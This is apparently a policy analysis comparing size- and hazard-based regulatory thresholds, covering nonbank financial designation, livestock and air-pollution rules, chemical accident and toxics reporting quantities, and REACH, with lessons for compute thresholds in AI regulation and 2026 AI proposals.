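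The insurance industry strongly supported the move from size to activities. GFIA, a global federation of insurance associations, called it a fundamental flaw to apply extra measures only to insurers named on a list, and said it knew of no insurer that posed a systemic risk on its own. AIG is a counterexample, since the American government rescued it in 2008 after huge losses connected with credit default swaps. The industry can fairly reply that selling these swaps was not ordinary insurance, which supports regulating the activity.

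### What an activity-based rule needs

GE Capital's short-term borrowing shows what regulators would have to do to control a danger without singling out a firm.

Regulators would have had to specify which activity to regulate. Commercial paper is easy to define, but it provided only $43 billion of GE Capital's $98 billion of short-term funding in 2012. Deposits provided another $47 billion, and the remaining $8 billion or so came from sources such as notes sold mostly to individual investors. A rule for commercial paper alone would have missed more than half of this funding, and GE Capital could have avoided it by selling more of the notes instead. A rule for all short-term borrowing would have been harder to avoid, but it would also have covered thousands of firms whose borrowing poses no danger to others. Regulators would probably have exempted small amounts, which would have brought back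 a size threshold, though one based on the amount of the activity instead of the size of the firm.

Regulators would then have to observe the activity wherever it takes place. Banks file detailed reports every quarter, but a finance company with no federal supervisor may not. The Council can ask the Office of Financial Research for data, and the Council's 2026 proposal relies on staff at its member agencies to monitor markets.

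Regulating an activity also requires authority over everyone who carries it out, or the activity will move to firms outside the rule. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission dealt with part of the GE Capital problem from the investors' side. It required certain money market funds for institutions, but not funds for individual investors, to let their share price move with the value of their holdings, so that a loss would no longer have to appear as a sudden fall below $1. The Commission could apply this to both large and small funds because it regulates them all. No single agency had similar authority over the companies that issue commercial paper, many of which are not financial firms.

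Finally, regulators need a reason to think that the harm comes from the activity and not from the firm. They can check this by imagining the same amount of activity divided among smaller firms. If ten companies had each issued $4.3 billion of commercial paper instead of GE Capital issuing $43 billion, the failure of one would have caused much smaller losses, so that harm depends on the size of the firm. But if investors had lost confidence in commercial paper in general, they could have abandoned all ten companies at once. Dividing up the activity would have done little to prevent that harm, because it depends on the activity itself. The Council found evidence of both kinds of harm at GE Capital, where the failure of one very large borrower could have started a run on the whole market.

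### Failures that spread through whole firms

Critics of the activities-based approach argue that firms fail as a whole. When lenders lose confidence in a company, they refuse to renew any of its borrowing, and losses in one business can leave it unable to pay the debts of another. AIG's credit default swaps brought down a group that also sold ordinary insurance. Some of the most effective protections, such as capital requirements and plans for an orderly bankruptcy, also apply to whole companies and are hard to adapt to a single product.

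Activities that are fairly safe separately may also be dangerous in combination, as Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds and uninsured deposits were. The Council's case against GE Capital likewise combined its short-term funding, the size of its loan portfolio and its complicated structure. Separate rules for each activity could miss such firms unless someone examined the whole balance sheet.

Designation, however, cannot easily deal with a risk spread over hundreds of firms, each too small to matter alone. An activities-based rule suits that case much better. The two approaches are compatible, and the Council has kept both available since 2019. Its critics have the stronger argument about which to use first, because when a danger comes from one firm's particular mix of businesses, a Council that starts with activities may lose time before it considers the firm.

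### Who can make regulators act

The Council cannot write most activity-based rules itself. The act lets it recommend stricter standards to the agency responsible for an activity, but the recommendations are not binding. Authority over insurers is especially scattered because the states regulate them. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the Council cited the lack of a federal insurance regulator as one of its reasons for designating insurers.

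Supporters of the approach reply that the existing agencies know their own markets best, which is often true. The 2026 proposal would also put some pressure on these agencies by letting the Council notify them of a risk in writing and set a deadline for a reply. An agency would be expected to say what it would do and when. But if the reply was inadequate, the Council's strongest remaining option would be to designate the firms involved, and the same proposal would make designation harder. Agencies and firms have less reason to act voluntarily when designation is so unlikely.

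### Whether the approach has meant no action

An official audit supports part of the claim that the approach has led to inaction. The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a council of government inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The Oversight Council selected no firm for designation in that time. Its committee on designations never met, although its charter required quarterly meetings.

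The auditors did not consider this a failure. The Council told them that the committee had no firms to discuss, and that two other committees were meeting regularly to look for risks. The member agencies said in a questionnaire that the Council could do its job without the committee's meetings. But these agencies were partly assessing their own work. The auditors also declined to judge whether the guidance was adequate, because the Council was about to change it.

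The 2019 guidance also cannot have caused the halt in designations, which began after MetLife's in December 2014, five years before the Council changed its approach. The court's ruling and the change of administration in 2017 are more likely explanations for the early part of that gap. The audit also provides little evidence about the 2023 guidance, which had been in effect for only about six months when the audit period ended. Designating a firm takes much longer than that if the Council has to study it closely and the firm contests the decision.

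The lack of designations could mean that regulators dealt with every dangerous activity early, or that nobody looked hard enough. To tell which, an auditor would need a list showing which risks the Council identified, what each agency did about them, and whether the activity then became safer or moved elsewhere. The 2026 audit does not provide such a list.

Outsiders may find it difficult to compile such a list, because under the 2026 proposal the Council expects much of its early work on activities to be informal and nonpublic. When the Council designated GE Capital, it published its reasons, and three years later it published figures that anyone could compare with them. A private conversation between two agencies about a risky product leaves no comparable public record, whether or not the agencies fix the problem.

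## Farms and factories under US pollution thresholds

US pollution law allows a more direct test of size thresholds than financial law does, because pollution is easier to measure than the danger a bank or insurer poses. Researchers can sample a river downstream of a farm to see whether a rule has made the water cleaner. Federal water rules for livestock farms depend heavily on the number of animals, and many air rules for factories start to apply at a fixed number of tons of pollution a year.

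### Hog farms and the 2,500-head line

Large hog farms produce more manure than nearby cropland can easily use. Crop farmers often do not want it because chemical fertiliser costs less to transport and is easier to match to a crop's needs. Livestock farmers therefore have a reason to spread more manure than plants can absorb, as Sneeringer and Key (2010) explain in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*. Rain then washes the excess into streams, where it can kill fish and contaminate drinking water.

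The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has three classes for farms that confine animals. EPA (2020) explains the classes in a brochure for farmers, and an EPA table lists the limits for each kind of animal. The limits for hogs depend on the animals' weight, since small hogs produce less manure.

| Class | Hogs of 55 pounds or more | Hogs under 55 pounds | What brings a farm under the federal rules |
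|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,500 or more | 10,000 or more | Size alone |
| Medium | 750 to 2,499 | 3,000 to 9,999 | A man-made ditch or pipe carries manure to water, the animals touch water, or officials designate the farm |
| Small | Fewer than 750 | Fewer than 3,000 | Officials designate the farm as a significant polluter |

Below 2,500 head, whether a farm is regulated depends mostly on what it does. Officials can also designate a smaller farm, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model below 10^25 FLOP.

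The 2,500-head threshold became more important in 2003, when new rules required every large farm to apply for a permit. Before then, a large farm could avoid applying by saying that it would release manure only in a major storm. The new rules also required large farms to plan their use of manure so that they spread no more than the soil and crops could take. Some farms had to rent more land or pay to haul manure away. In 2008, after lawsuits from industry and environmental groups, the EPA stopped requiring every large farm to apply but strengthened the requirements for managing manure.

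*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) tested whether farmers stayed small to avoid these rules. The two US Department of Agriculture economists compared the national farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. They looked at farms that only raise hogs to market weight, so the 2,500-head limit applied to all of them. The limit was the same in both years, but the requirements for farms above it became much stricter.

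Researchers used regression discontinuity to look for bunching in farm sizes. Hog farms were growing anyway, and between the 2002 and 2007 censuses the number with fewer than 1,700 hogs fell while the number with more than 3,500 rose. But the distribution of farm sizes was smooth around 2,500 hogs in 2002 and had a sharp break there by 2007.

In a summary of the work, Sneeringer and Key (2012) estimate that 8% of the potentially regulated farms near the line avoided the rules by staying just below it. The figure reached 23% in some states. The 8% is a share of farms near the line, not of all American hog farms. The comparison with 2002 makes a preference for round numbers an unlikely explanation, but it does less to rule out other changes during those five years. For example, the census would show a similar break if builders had begun selling a standard barn for 2,400 hogs because it was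 cheap to ventilate.

Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the line. A farmer who has already paid for a barn with 3,000 places loses money by leaving 501 empty, while a farmer planning a barn can build a smaller one. AI developers are more like the second farmer, since they choose a size for each new model. The hog study therefore suggests that a compute line would affect later models more than existing ones.

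### Many farms below the line or fewer above it

Sneeringer and Key warn that avoidance may make the regulation less effective, but their census data cover farm sizes and not water quality.

Suppose a district needs room for 12,000 hogs. Farmers could build three farms of 4,000 or five farms of 2,400, and the hogs would produce the same amount of manure either way. If the federal duties cut runoff per hog by 20%, the three large farms would pollute as much as 9,600 unregulated hogs, while the five smaller ones would pollute as much as 12,000. Using smaller farms to avoid the duties would therefore increase pollution by a quarter.

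However, five farms in different places might have more cropland within reach than three, and could spread their manure more thinly. The amount of manure per acre affects runoff, but a head count doesn't account for acreage. Finding out whether smaller farms are cleaner in practice therefore requires measuring pollution in the water.

The best evidence comes from Iowa, which raises about a third of American hogs. In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) linked state records of hog farms to pollution monitors downstream. The 2003 rules lowered ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms by 6% to 8%. The improvement was greatest in months of heavy rain, which suggests that the rules reduced spills and runoff from fields. They found little or no evidence of improvement in phosphorus or in dissolved oxygen, which fish need.

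Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025) reports that pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which the new rules exempted. The number of these farms also grew relative to large ones, and the study found that the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall. Chen attributes the growth partly to the rules, which gave people a reason to enter the industry below the size cut-off. The data cover 2000 to 2012, long enough for many new farms to open.

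Researchers could not distinguish the overall effect from zero, so it could still have been a small improvement or a small deterioration. Some of the new mid-sized farms would probably have opened even without the rules, to meet demand for pork. But the pattern fits what Sneeringer and Key found, and it is fairly good evidence on the question about many small farms, because it shows no sign that farms below the threshold were clean enough to make up for their numbers.

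In a working paper on Iowa and North Carolina, Palandri also finds pollution from farms below the federal threshold. In Iowa, each additional livestock operation in a drainage area raised phosphorus downstream by 6.0% and reactive nitrogen by 1.6%. Pollution increased with herd size, so the number of animals is a reasonable proxy for a farm's hazard. But the federal threshold applies to each farm separately, while the river receives manure from every farm upstream.

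A lower threshold would cover more mid-sized farms. Agricultural Policy Review's *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* reports that Iowa requires manure plans from farms with about 1,250 hogs or more, half the federal threshold. Many farms that were exempt from the stricter federal rules therefore still had some state duties, yet the water below mid-sized farms got worse.

### What a factory could emit

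The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, classifies plants by how much pollution they could release. A plant is a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one pollutant or 25 tons of any combination, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources under the Clean Air Act*. These pollutants include benzene and some metals, which can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. Major sources must meet strict standards based on the best-controlled plants in their industry. Other plants, called area sources, face looser requirements.

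A plant's potential emissions are what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year, within any legal limits on its operation. A hypothetical paint line that releases 5 pounds of solvent an hour could release 43,800 pounds, or 21.9 tons, over the 8,760 hours in a year. It is a major source even if the owner runs it for only 2,000 hours that year and releases 5 tons.

Actual emissions would be an awkward trigger for regulation, because officials would know them only after the pollution had occurred, and a plant could move in and out of the rules as its orders rose and fell. Officials can calculate potential emissions from a plant's design before construction, just as a developer can estimate training compute before training a model. Potential emissions are also closer to hazard, because they describe what the plant could release regardless of how its owner is using it.

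The owner can avoid the major-source rules by accepting a legal restriction. Mitchell Williams' *EPA Oversight of Synthetic Minor Source Permitting* describes a "synthetic minor" source as one that could exceed the threshold but accepts permit limits, such as limits on emission rates or controls on the process, to stay below it. If the owner of the paint line accepts a cap of 3,000 operating hours a year, its potential emissions fall to 7.5 tons.

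The effect on pollution depends on how busy the plant was. The table compares the cap with a major-source standard that removes 90% of emissions. The 90% figure is invented.

| Hours run before | Emissions before | With a 3,000-hour cap | With the major-source standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 tons | 5 tons | 0.5 tons |
| 6,000 | 15 tons | 7.5 tons | 1.5 tons |

The cap halves the busier plant's emissions, so avoiding the threshold can make the air cleaner. The quieter plant's emissions stay the same because it loses only operating hours it was not using. Both plants would have emitted far less under the full standard, and the busier plant's owner may move the lost production to another site.

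The cap also achieves nothing if the owner ignores it. The EPA Office of Inspector General warned in *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) that without clear and enforceable limits, plants may release enough pollution that they should have been under the stricter rules. The office recommended new guidance on writing the permits that set these limits, and steps to ensure that every state lets the public take part in permit decisions.

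Inspectors give particular attention to plants just under the threshold. They call such a plant an "SM-80" if its permit allows emissions above 80% of the threshold, which for a single hazardous pollutant means between 8 and 10 tons a year. In a later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the EPA had not ensured that two of the largest air agencies, Texas's environmental commission and California's South Coast district, identified and inspected these plants. Smith, in *EPA's Inspector General Criticizes Agency Oversight of California and Texas Air Compliance*, attributes the two agencies' failures partly to the EPA's poor oversight.

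Even so, the SM-80 category would be useful for other size thresholds too. A plant that has promised to stay slightly below a threshold is the one most likely to cross it by accident or by cheating. For AI, the equivalent would be a register of models trained with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It would help regulators check developers' figures and give statisticians some of the data they need to look for bunching.

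### Whether a plant can leave the class

A plant that installs good controls may cut its emissions well below the 10- or 25-ton threshold. The government has changed its policy several times on whether such a plant can then leave the major-source class.

In May 1995 the EPA adopted a policy known as "once in, always in". A plant could avoid major-source status by cutting its potential emissions before the first deadline for complying with a standard. If it was still a major source on that date, it remained one permanently. The EPA proposed replacing the policy in 2007 but never finished that rule. It withdrew the policy in a January 2018 memorandum (EPA, 2025).

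| Date | What changed | Could a plant leave after the first deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | EPA guidance | No |
| January 2018 | EPA memorandum | Yes, with an enforceable limit below the threshold |
| November 2020 | EPA rule | Yes, at any time |
| September 2024 | EPA rule | Yes, but sources of seven persistent pollutants kept the stricter standards |
| June 2025 | Congress repealed the 2024 rule | Yes |
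| January 2026 | EPA restored the 2020 text | Yes |

The 2024 rule concerned pollutants that remain in the environment and build up in living things, such as mercury. It partly corrected a weakness in the threshold, which is 10 tons for every hazardous air pollutant, however poisonous. Federal rules on chemical accidents, by contrast, set a separate quantity for each substance. Congress repealed the rule by votes of 52 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 212 in the House, according to the office of Senator John Curtis, who sponsored the repeal.

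Opponents of release worry about plants that have already cut their emissions to meet the standards. Suppose a plant emitted 40 tons a year of mixed pollutants before it met its standard and 4 tons afterwards. Under the 1995 policy, it has to stay near 4 tons. If it can leave the class by accepting a limit just below 25 tons, its owner could run the controls less often or replace them with cheaper ones, and legally emit about six times as much. The Harvard program considers this a serious danger to people living nearby.

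Supporters point to a different kind of plant, one that still emits 28 tons after meeting its standard. Under the 1995 policy, it gains nothing by cutting further, because it will be a major source either way. If cutting to 24 tons would release it from the stricter rules, the owner might pay for the extra reduction. Curtis made this argument against the 2024 rule, saying it punished companies no matter how much they invested in cleaner equipment. That rule kept the stricter standards only for sources of seven pollutants, so the complaint fits the broader 1995 policy better.

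Both effects are possible, and the balance depends on how many plants of each kind there are. According to the Harvard program, the EPA estimated that the 2020 rule would increase emissions by 919 to 1,258 tons a year. That is about as much as 37 to 50 plants would add if each went from zero to 25 tons. The EPA was justifying the rule and had no reason to exaggerate its harm, so the estimate is better evidence than a general argument about incentives. It is still a forecast, and a total in tons does not measure how toxic the extra pollution would be.

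EPA's January 2026 rule, *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule Reclassification*, settled which text applies but not whether that text is lawful. Environmental groups had sued over the 2020 version. In November 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington set a schedule for that case and moved questions about the definition of "potential to emit" into a separate one, according to Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case* (2025). The second case may matter more in the long run, because a change in how officials calculate potential emissions would move plants above or below the 10- or 25-ton thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves.

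Permanent classification would be easier to defend for AI models than for factories, because a finished model does not become less hazardous with age. A factory's emissions can fall, so keeping a cleaner plant under the strict rules has a drawback.

### A limit for soot applied to carbon dioxide

Under other parts of the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit to build or enlarge a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons in some industries. Plants also need a separate operating permit starting at 100 tons. These thresholds work reasonably well for pollutants such as soot and sulphur dioxide, which only large plants emit in such quantities.

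These thresholds do not work for carbon dioxide, which every boiler releases in large amounts. Heating an ordinary house with gas produces a few tons a year, so a large apartment building can exceed 100 tons. According to Midpage's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases fell within the Act's general definition of an air pollutant, and the EPA then set greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The EPA concluded that regulating the gases under any part of the Act also brought them into the permit programmes, so the thresholds would have covered millions of small sources, including schools, churches, offices and shops.

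In 2010 the EPA responded with the Tailoring Rule, which set thresholds of 75,000 and 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases. The higher figure was a thousand times the lowest number in the Act. The change made the thresholds a better guide to hazard, because a ton of carbon dioxide does far less damage than a ton of soot. But the EPA had no power to change the thresholds of 100 and 250 tons that Congress had written into the law. California's officials likewise cannot change the 10^26 threshold themselves.

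In its June 2014 decision on the rule, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the EPA could not require a permit solely because of a plant's greenhouse gases. Montgomery, Sawula and colleagues (2014) quote the majority's view that letting the agency rewrite the thresholds would deal "a severe blow to the Constitution's separation of powers". But seven justices let the EPA require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that already needed a permit because of other pollutants, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* points out.

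The decision only slightly reduced the share of emissions the EPA could regulate. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects EPA's Expansive Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* reports that the plants already under permit produced about 83% of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, while the additional sources the EPA had wanted to regulate produced only 3%. A plant's other pollutants were therefore a good proxy for its greenhouse gases, since both come largely from burning fuel. This proxy would miss a plant that released a lot of carbon dioxide and little else.

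In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding that served as the basis for federal climate rules, and health and environmental groups sued, according to NTD's *Groups Sue EPA Over Repeal of Finding That Served as Basis for* (2026).

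## Chemical rules that set a different quantity for each substance

Two other EPA programmes adjust the threshold to the chemical, unlike the uniform 10-ton threshold for hazardous air pollutants. The Risk Management Program tries to prevent accidents at plants that store dangerous substances, and the Toxics Release Inventory requires plants to report what they release. Both still apply only above a set quantity, but that quantity is lower for more hazardous substances. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, instead uses the quantity of a substance to decide how much testing it needs.

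### How the accident programme sets its quantities

Congress ordered the accident programme in 1990, six years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) covered 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of explosives. A plant enters the programme if one process, including any connected tanks, holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance at any one time. The plant must then work out its worst possible release and file a risk management plan with the EPA.

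The EPA scored each toxic substance on its toxicity, measured mainly by the dose or concentration that killed half the animals in a test, and on its volatility, or how readily it gets into the air. Volatility matters because a poison that stays in a puddle is unlikely to reach people nearby. The agency gave substances with similar scores the same threshold, choosing from seven quantities between 500 and 20,000 pounds. It set the threshold for all flammable substances at 10,000 pounds, based on the danger of an exploding vapour cloud.

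A plant that holds 6,000 pounds of each of four toxic substances illustrates the effect of the current thresholds in *Table 1 to § 68.130* of the regulations.

| Substance | Threshold (pounds) | 6,000 pounds as a share of the threshold | In the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsine, a gas used to make computer chips | 1,000 | 600% | Yes |
| Acrolein, a volatile liquid | 5,000 | 120% | Yes |
| Anhydrous (water-free) ammonia | 10,000 | 60% | No |
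| Acrylonitrile, a liquid used to make plastics | 20,000 | 30% | No |

A single threshold of 10,000 pounds would not cover a plant with 9,000 pounds of arsine, while one of 1,000 pounds would cover many small users of ammonia. The list also gives ammonia dissolved in water a threshold of 20,000 pounds, twice that of the pure gas, which escapes more easily.

The animal tests support the ranking of the substances better than the exact quantities. The EPA chose 500 pounds as the lowest threshold because that is about the size of a drum, and 20,000 pounds as the highest because plants typically handle that much. It acknowledged that smaller amounts could be dangerous. The threshold for explosives had a firmer basis, because the EPA calculated that 5,000 pounds could produce a blast pressure of 3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away, enough to kill people outside the plant. However, the list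 no longer includes the explosives class.

Some companies and other commenters wanted the thresholds to reflect local conditions, such as how many people live nearby. The EPA refused, partly because a chemical is just as hazardous wherever a plant keeps it. The programme therefore uses hazard to decide which plants it covers, but their duties depend on something closer to risk, which includes local conditions. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the lightest duties apply to processes that have had no accident with effects outside the plant in five years and have no schools, hospitals or similar places within reach of a worst-case release.

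A few exemptions depend on who holds a substance and what it is for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, farmers can hold any amount of ammonia as fertiliser without entering the programme, and flammable substances are exempt when a plant uses them as fuel or a retailer sells them as fuel.

### Plants that hold less

Because the programme counts the largest amount on site at one time, a plant can leave the programme by keeping a smaller stock and ordering more often. This may be an improvement, since the definition of "inherently safer technology" in the current rules, on eCFR, includes using less of a regulated substance. But a plant that keeps a smaller stock does not always use less over the year.

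Suppose a plant uses 90,000 pounds of a flammable gas a year and receives it in five deliveries of 18,000 pounds. If it switches to ten deliveries of 9,000 pounds, it drops below the threshold. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount that explodes, so the damaged area grows roughly with its two-thirds power. Halving the amount would therefore reduce the area damaged by the plant's worst explosion by about 37% (0.5^(2/3) ≈ 0.63).

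Each road accident would also damage 37% less land, but there would be twice as many trips. If the chance of an accident per trip stayed the same, the expected damage on the road would rise by 26% (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). Workers would also connect and disconnect hoses twice as often. Whether the change makes people safer overall depends on how likely accidents are at the plant and on the road, and on who lives near each. A plant that replaces the gas with something less hazardous avoids this trade-off.

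No study appears to compare accidents at plants that left the programme this way with accidents on the routes that supply them, so it is unclear how much danger has moved to transport. The EPA's 2026 proposal would change the information the agency collects from plants that leave. Asking them what replaced the chemical and how often deliveries arrive would provide some of the missing evidence.

### The explosion at West, Texas

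On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser business in the town of West, Texas, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reported that 15 people died, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured (*West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, 2016).

The business was already in the accident programme because of its ammonia tanks, which withstood the blast, according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*. Ammonium nitrate was not on the programme's list, so no amount of it would have brought a site into the programme. The 30 tons (60,000 pounds) were 12 times the threshold the EPA had once set for explosives, but that category would probably not have covered the fertiliser, because transport rules generally class it as an oxidiser, a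 substance that helps other materials burn.

The EPA missed ammonium nitrate because of how it chose substances to list, not because of the quantities it set. It had looked for substances that were very poisonous or highly flammable, and ammonium nitrate is neither. Its danger depends heavily on heat and on what is stored near it. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that a 1985 review warned against keeping it near heat or combustible materials, and that in 2002 the Board urged regulators to add reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate to their lists, which they did not do.

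After the explosion, the CSB asked the EPA to list fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate "at an appropriate threshold quantity", according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. It also wanted calculations of possible damage to reflect how this material explodes. The EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and told the CSB that it planned no immediate action.

The law partly covers gaps in the list through a general duty to prevent accidents, which applies to any "extremely hazardous substance", listed or not, in any quantity. But a plant does not have to register or file a plan under this duty, so officials may learn about an unlisted danger only after an accident. The listing also seems to have affected what people knew at West. The Board found that employees and emergency responders knew more about the hazards of the ammonia, which was on the list, than about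 those of the ammonium nitrate.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind or weaken much of a 2024 rule that had expanded the duties of plants in the programme. It estimates that this would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because they would no longer have to adopt certain safer technologies. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and a final rule was likely later in the year. The proposal does not change the threshold quantities or add ammonium nitrate to the list.

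The EPA argues that it has no specific data showing that some of the present requirements reduce accidents. But between 2004 and 2023, covered plants reported 1,468 accidents that began with equipment failure and 1,181 that began with human error. These reports can help the agency decide which requirements matter most, but they provide little information about unlisted substances or stocks just below a threshold, because plants that hold only those do not have to file reports.

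### Yearly quantities in the Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory bases its thresholds on how much of a chemical a plant handles in a year. The general threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical that the plant manufactures or processes, for example by mixing it into a product, and 10,000 pounds for one that it "otherwise uses", such as to clean machinery. The threshold for manufacturing and processing started at 75,000 pounds for 1987, according to J. J. Keller's *Thresholds for reporting* (2026).

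These general quantities depend on the activity, not on the chemical's toxicity. A plant compares the amount used in each activity with that activity's threshold, so a plant that manufactures 20,000 pounds of a chemical and uses another 9,000 pounds for cleaning does not have to report it.

EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) introduced much lower thresholds for toxic chemicals that last a long time in the environment and build up in living things. Congress later added some PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals that break down very slowly.

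| Chemical | Yearly threshold |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals, manufactured or processed | 25,000 pounds |
| Most listed chemicals, otherwise used | 10,000 pounds |
| Tetrabromobisphenol A, a flame retardant | 100 pounds |
| Listed PFAS | 100 pounds |
| Mercury | 10 pounds |
| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 gram |

The EPA based the 1999 changes on two kinds of measurement. One was a chemical's half-life, the time it takes for half of it to break down. If a plant releases a chemical at a steady rate, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at:

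amount = release per month × half-life in months / ln 2

A chemical released at a steady 10 pounds a month eventually builds up to about 29 pounds if its half-life is two months and about 870 pounds if it is five years. The EPA treated a chemical as persistent if its half-life was at least two months in water, soil or sediment, or two days in air. It treated a chemical as bioaccumulative if the concentration in fish and other aquatic life was at least 1,000 times the concentration in the water around them.

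The EPA relied on evidence to decide which chemicals needed a lower threshold, but the exact numbers were partly a matter of judgement. After also considering the cost of reporting, it chose 100 pounds for chemicals that met its criteria and 10 pounds for those that persist and accumulate the most. Dioxins needed a separate threshold because industrial plants produce them in such small amounts. Many commenters wanted it to be zero, but the agency chose 0.1 gram, about a hundred-millionth of the general threshold for manufacturing, so that companies would know clearly when to report.

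Congress also required that any new threshold the EPA sets still capture "a substantial majority of total releases" from the facilities covered. This test is useful because it is based on the amount of pollution that goes unreported, which matters more here than the number of plants that don't report.

Legislators themselves set the threshold for certain PFAS. According to the EPA, a defence law of December 2019 added them to the inventory at 100 pounds each. The agency's reason for such low thresholds is that even small releases can be of concern. When it proposed adding more PFAS in October 2024, again at 100 pounds, it cited links to cancer, liver and kidney damage, and harm to development. These links are good evidence for listing the chemicals, but a uniform threshold cannot reflect differences in toxicity among them.

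A low threshold can also fail if plants do not have to count all of the substance they handle. An exemption originally let companies ignore PFAS present at low concentrations in mixtures. A plant using 50,000 pounds of a coating that contained 0.5% PFAS would have handled 250 pounds of PFAS, well above the threshold, and might not have reported any of it. EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023) moved the listed PFAS into the same class as mercury and dioxins, where the exemption does not apply.

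### REACH and the substances made in small amounts

Under REACH, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over* counts nearly 90,000 registrations during the ten-year phase-in for existing chemicals. The required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The lowest band requires fairly basic information, while the higher ones can require long animal studies.

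Volume is a reasonable guide to how many people a substance might reach. Higher volume also makes testing more affordable. A study that costs €100,000 adds €20,000 per tonne for a company that sells 5 tonnes a year, but only €100 per tonne for one that sells 1,000.

The weakness is that a very hazardous substance sold in small amounts gets the least testing. The basic tests may miss harm that appears only after years of exposure, and the low volume means that nobody has to do the longer tests. The American programmes can set a low threshold for such a substance only because someone has already found that it is hazardous. A broader criticism, made in a Dutch paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen, is that the information REACH requires is not enough to identify certain hazardous properties.

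The European Commission had planned a full revision of REACH, but Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced on 27 April 2026 that it would not propose one. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) notes that the Commission could still require more data on low-volume substances by amending the law's annexes, which does not involve the European Parliament. By September it was unclear which changes the Commission would pursue, according to Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

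Regulators could account for the combined effect of chemicals that people encounter together. REACH mostly assesses chemicals one at a time, and the American accident programme has a similar gap. A plant with 9,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia and 4,500 pounds of acrolein holds 90% of the threshold quantity of each, so the programme does not cover it. If regulators added the two fractions, the total would be 1.8, above a combined limit of 1. The European Union's separate rules on major chemical accidents, known as Seveso, already add fractions this way for substances with similar hazards.

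### What a regulator has to know first

To set quantities by hazard, a regulator needs a list of the hazards and measurements of how harm varies with amount. West shows what happens when the list is incomplete. Without the measurements, the regulator cannot tell whether the threshold for a substance should be 10 pounds or 10,000.

Chemical regulators can base each quantity on animal tests, half-lives and blast calculations, and a pound of arsine is as toxic at one plant as at another. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in hazard, because developers' methods and data also matter. The separate 10^23 threshold for biological models resembled the chemical rules, but the government had no measured relation between compute and biological harm to base it on.

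A regulator that wanted separate compute thresholds for hacking and biology would need to test many models of different sizes on dangerous tasks in each field. It would also need developers to disclose how much compute each model took to train.

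## Proposals of 2026 for a different trigger

Critics of the present AI thresholds have proposed other ways to choose which developers to regulate. Some would combine compute with company size or use money instead. Others would test models directly or regulate activities, such as using a model before its release. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal proposals.

### A lower compute line for large companies

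The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover only developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

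Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. They would also publish a risk report every six months and hire an outside evaluator to review it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, thinks the compute line is too low. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Sacks responded that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that rich companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He also said that the leading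 models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line.

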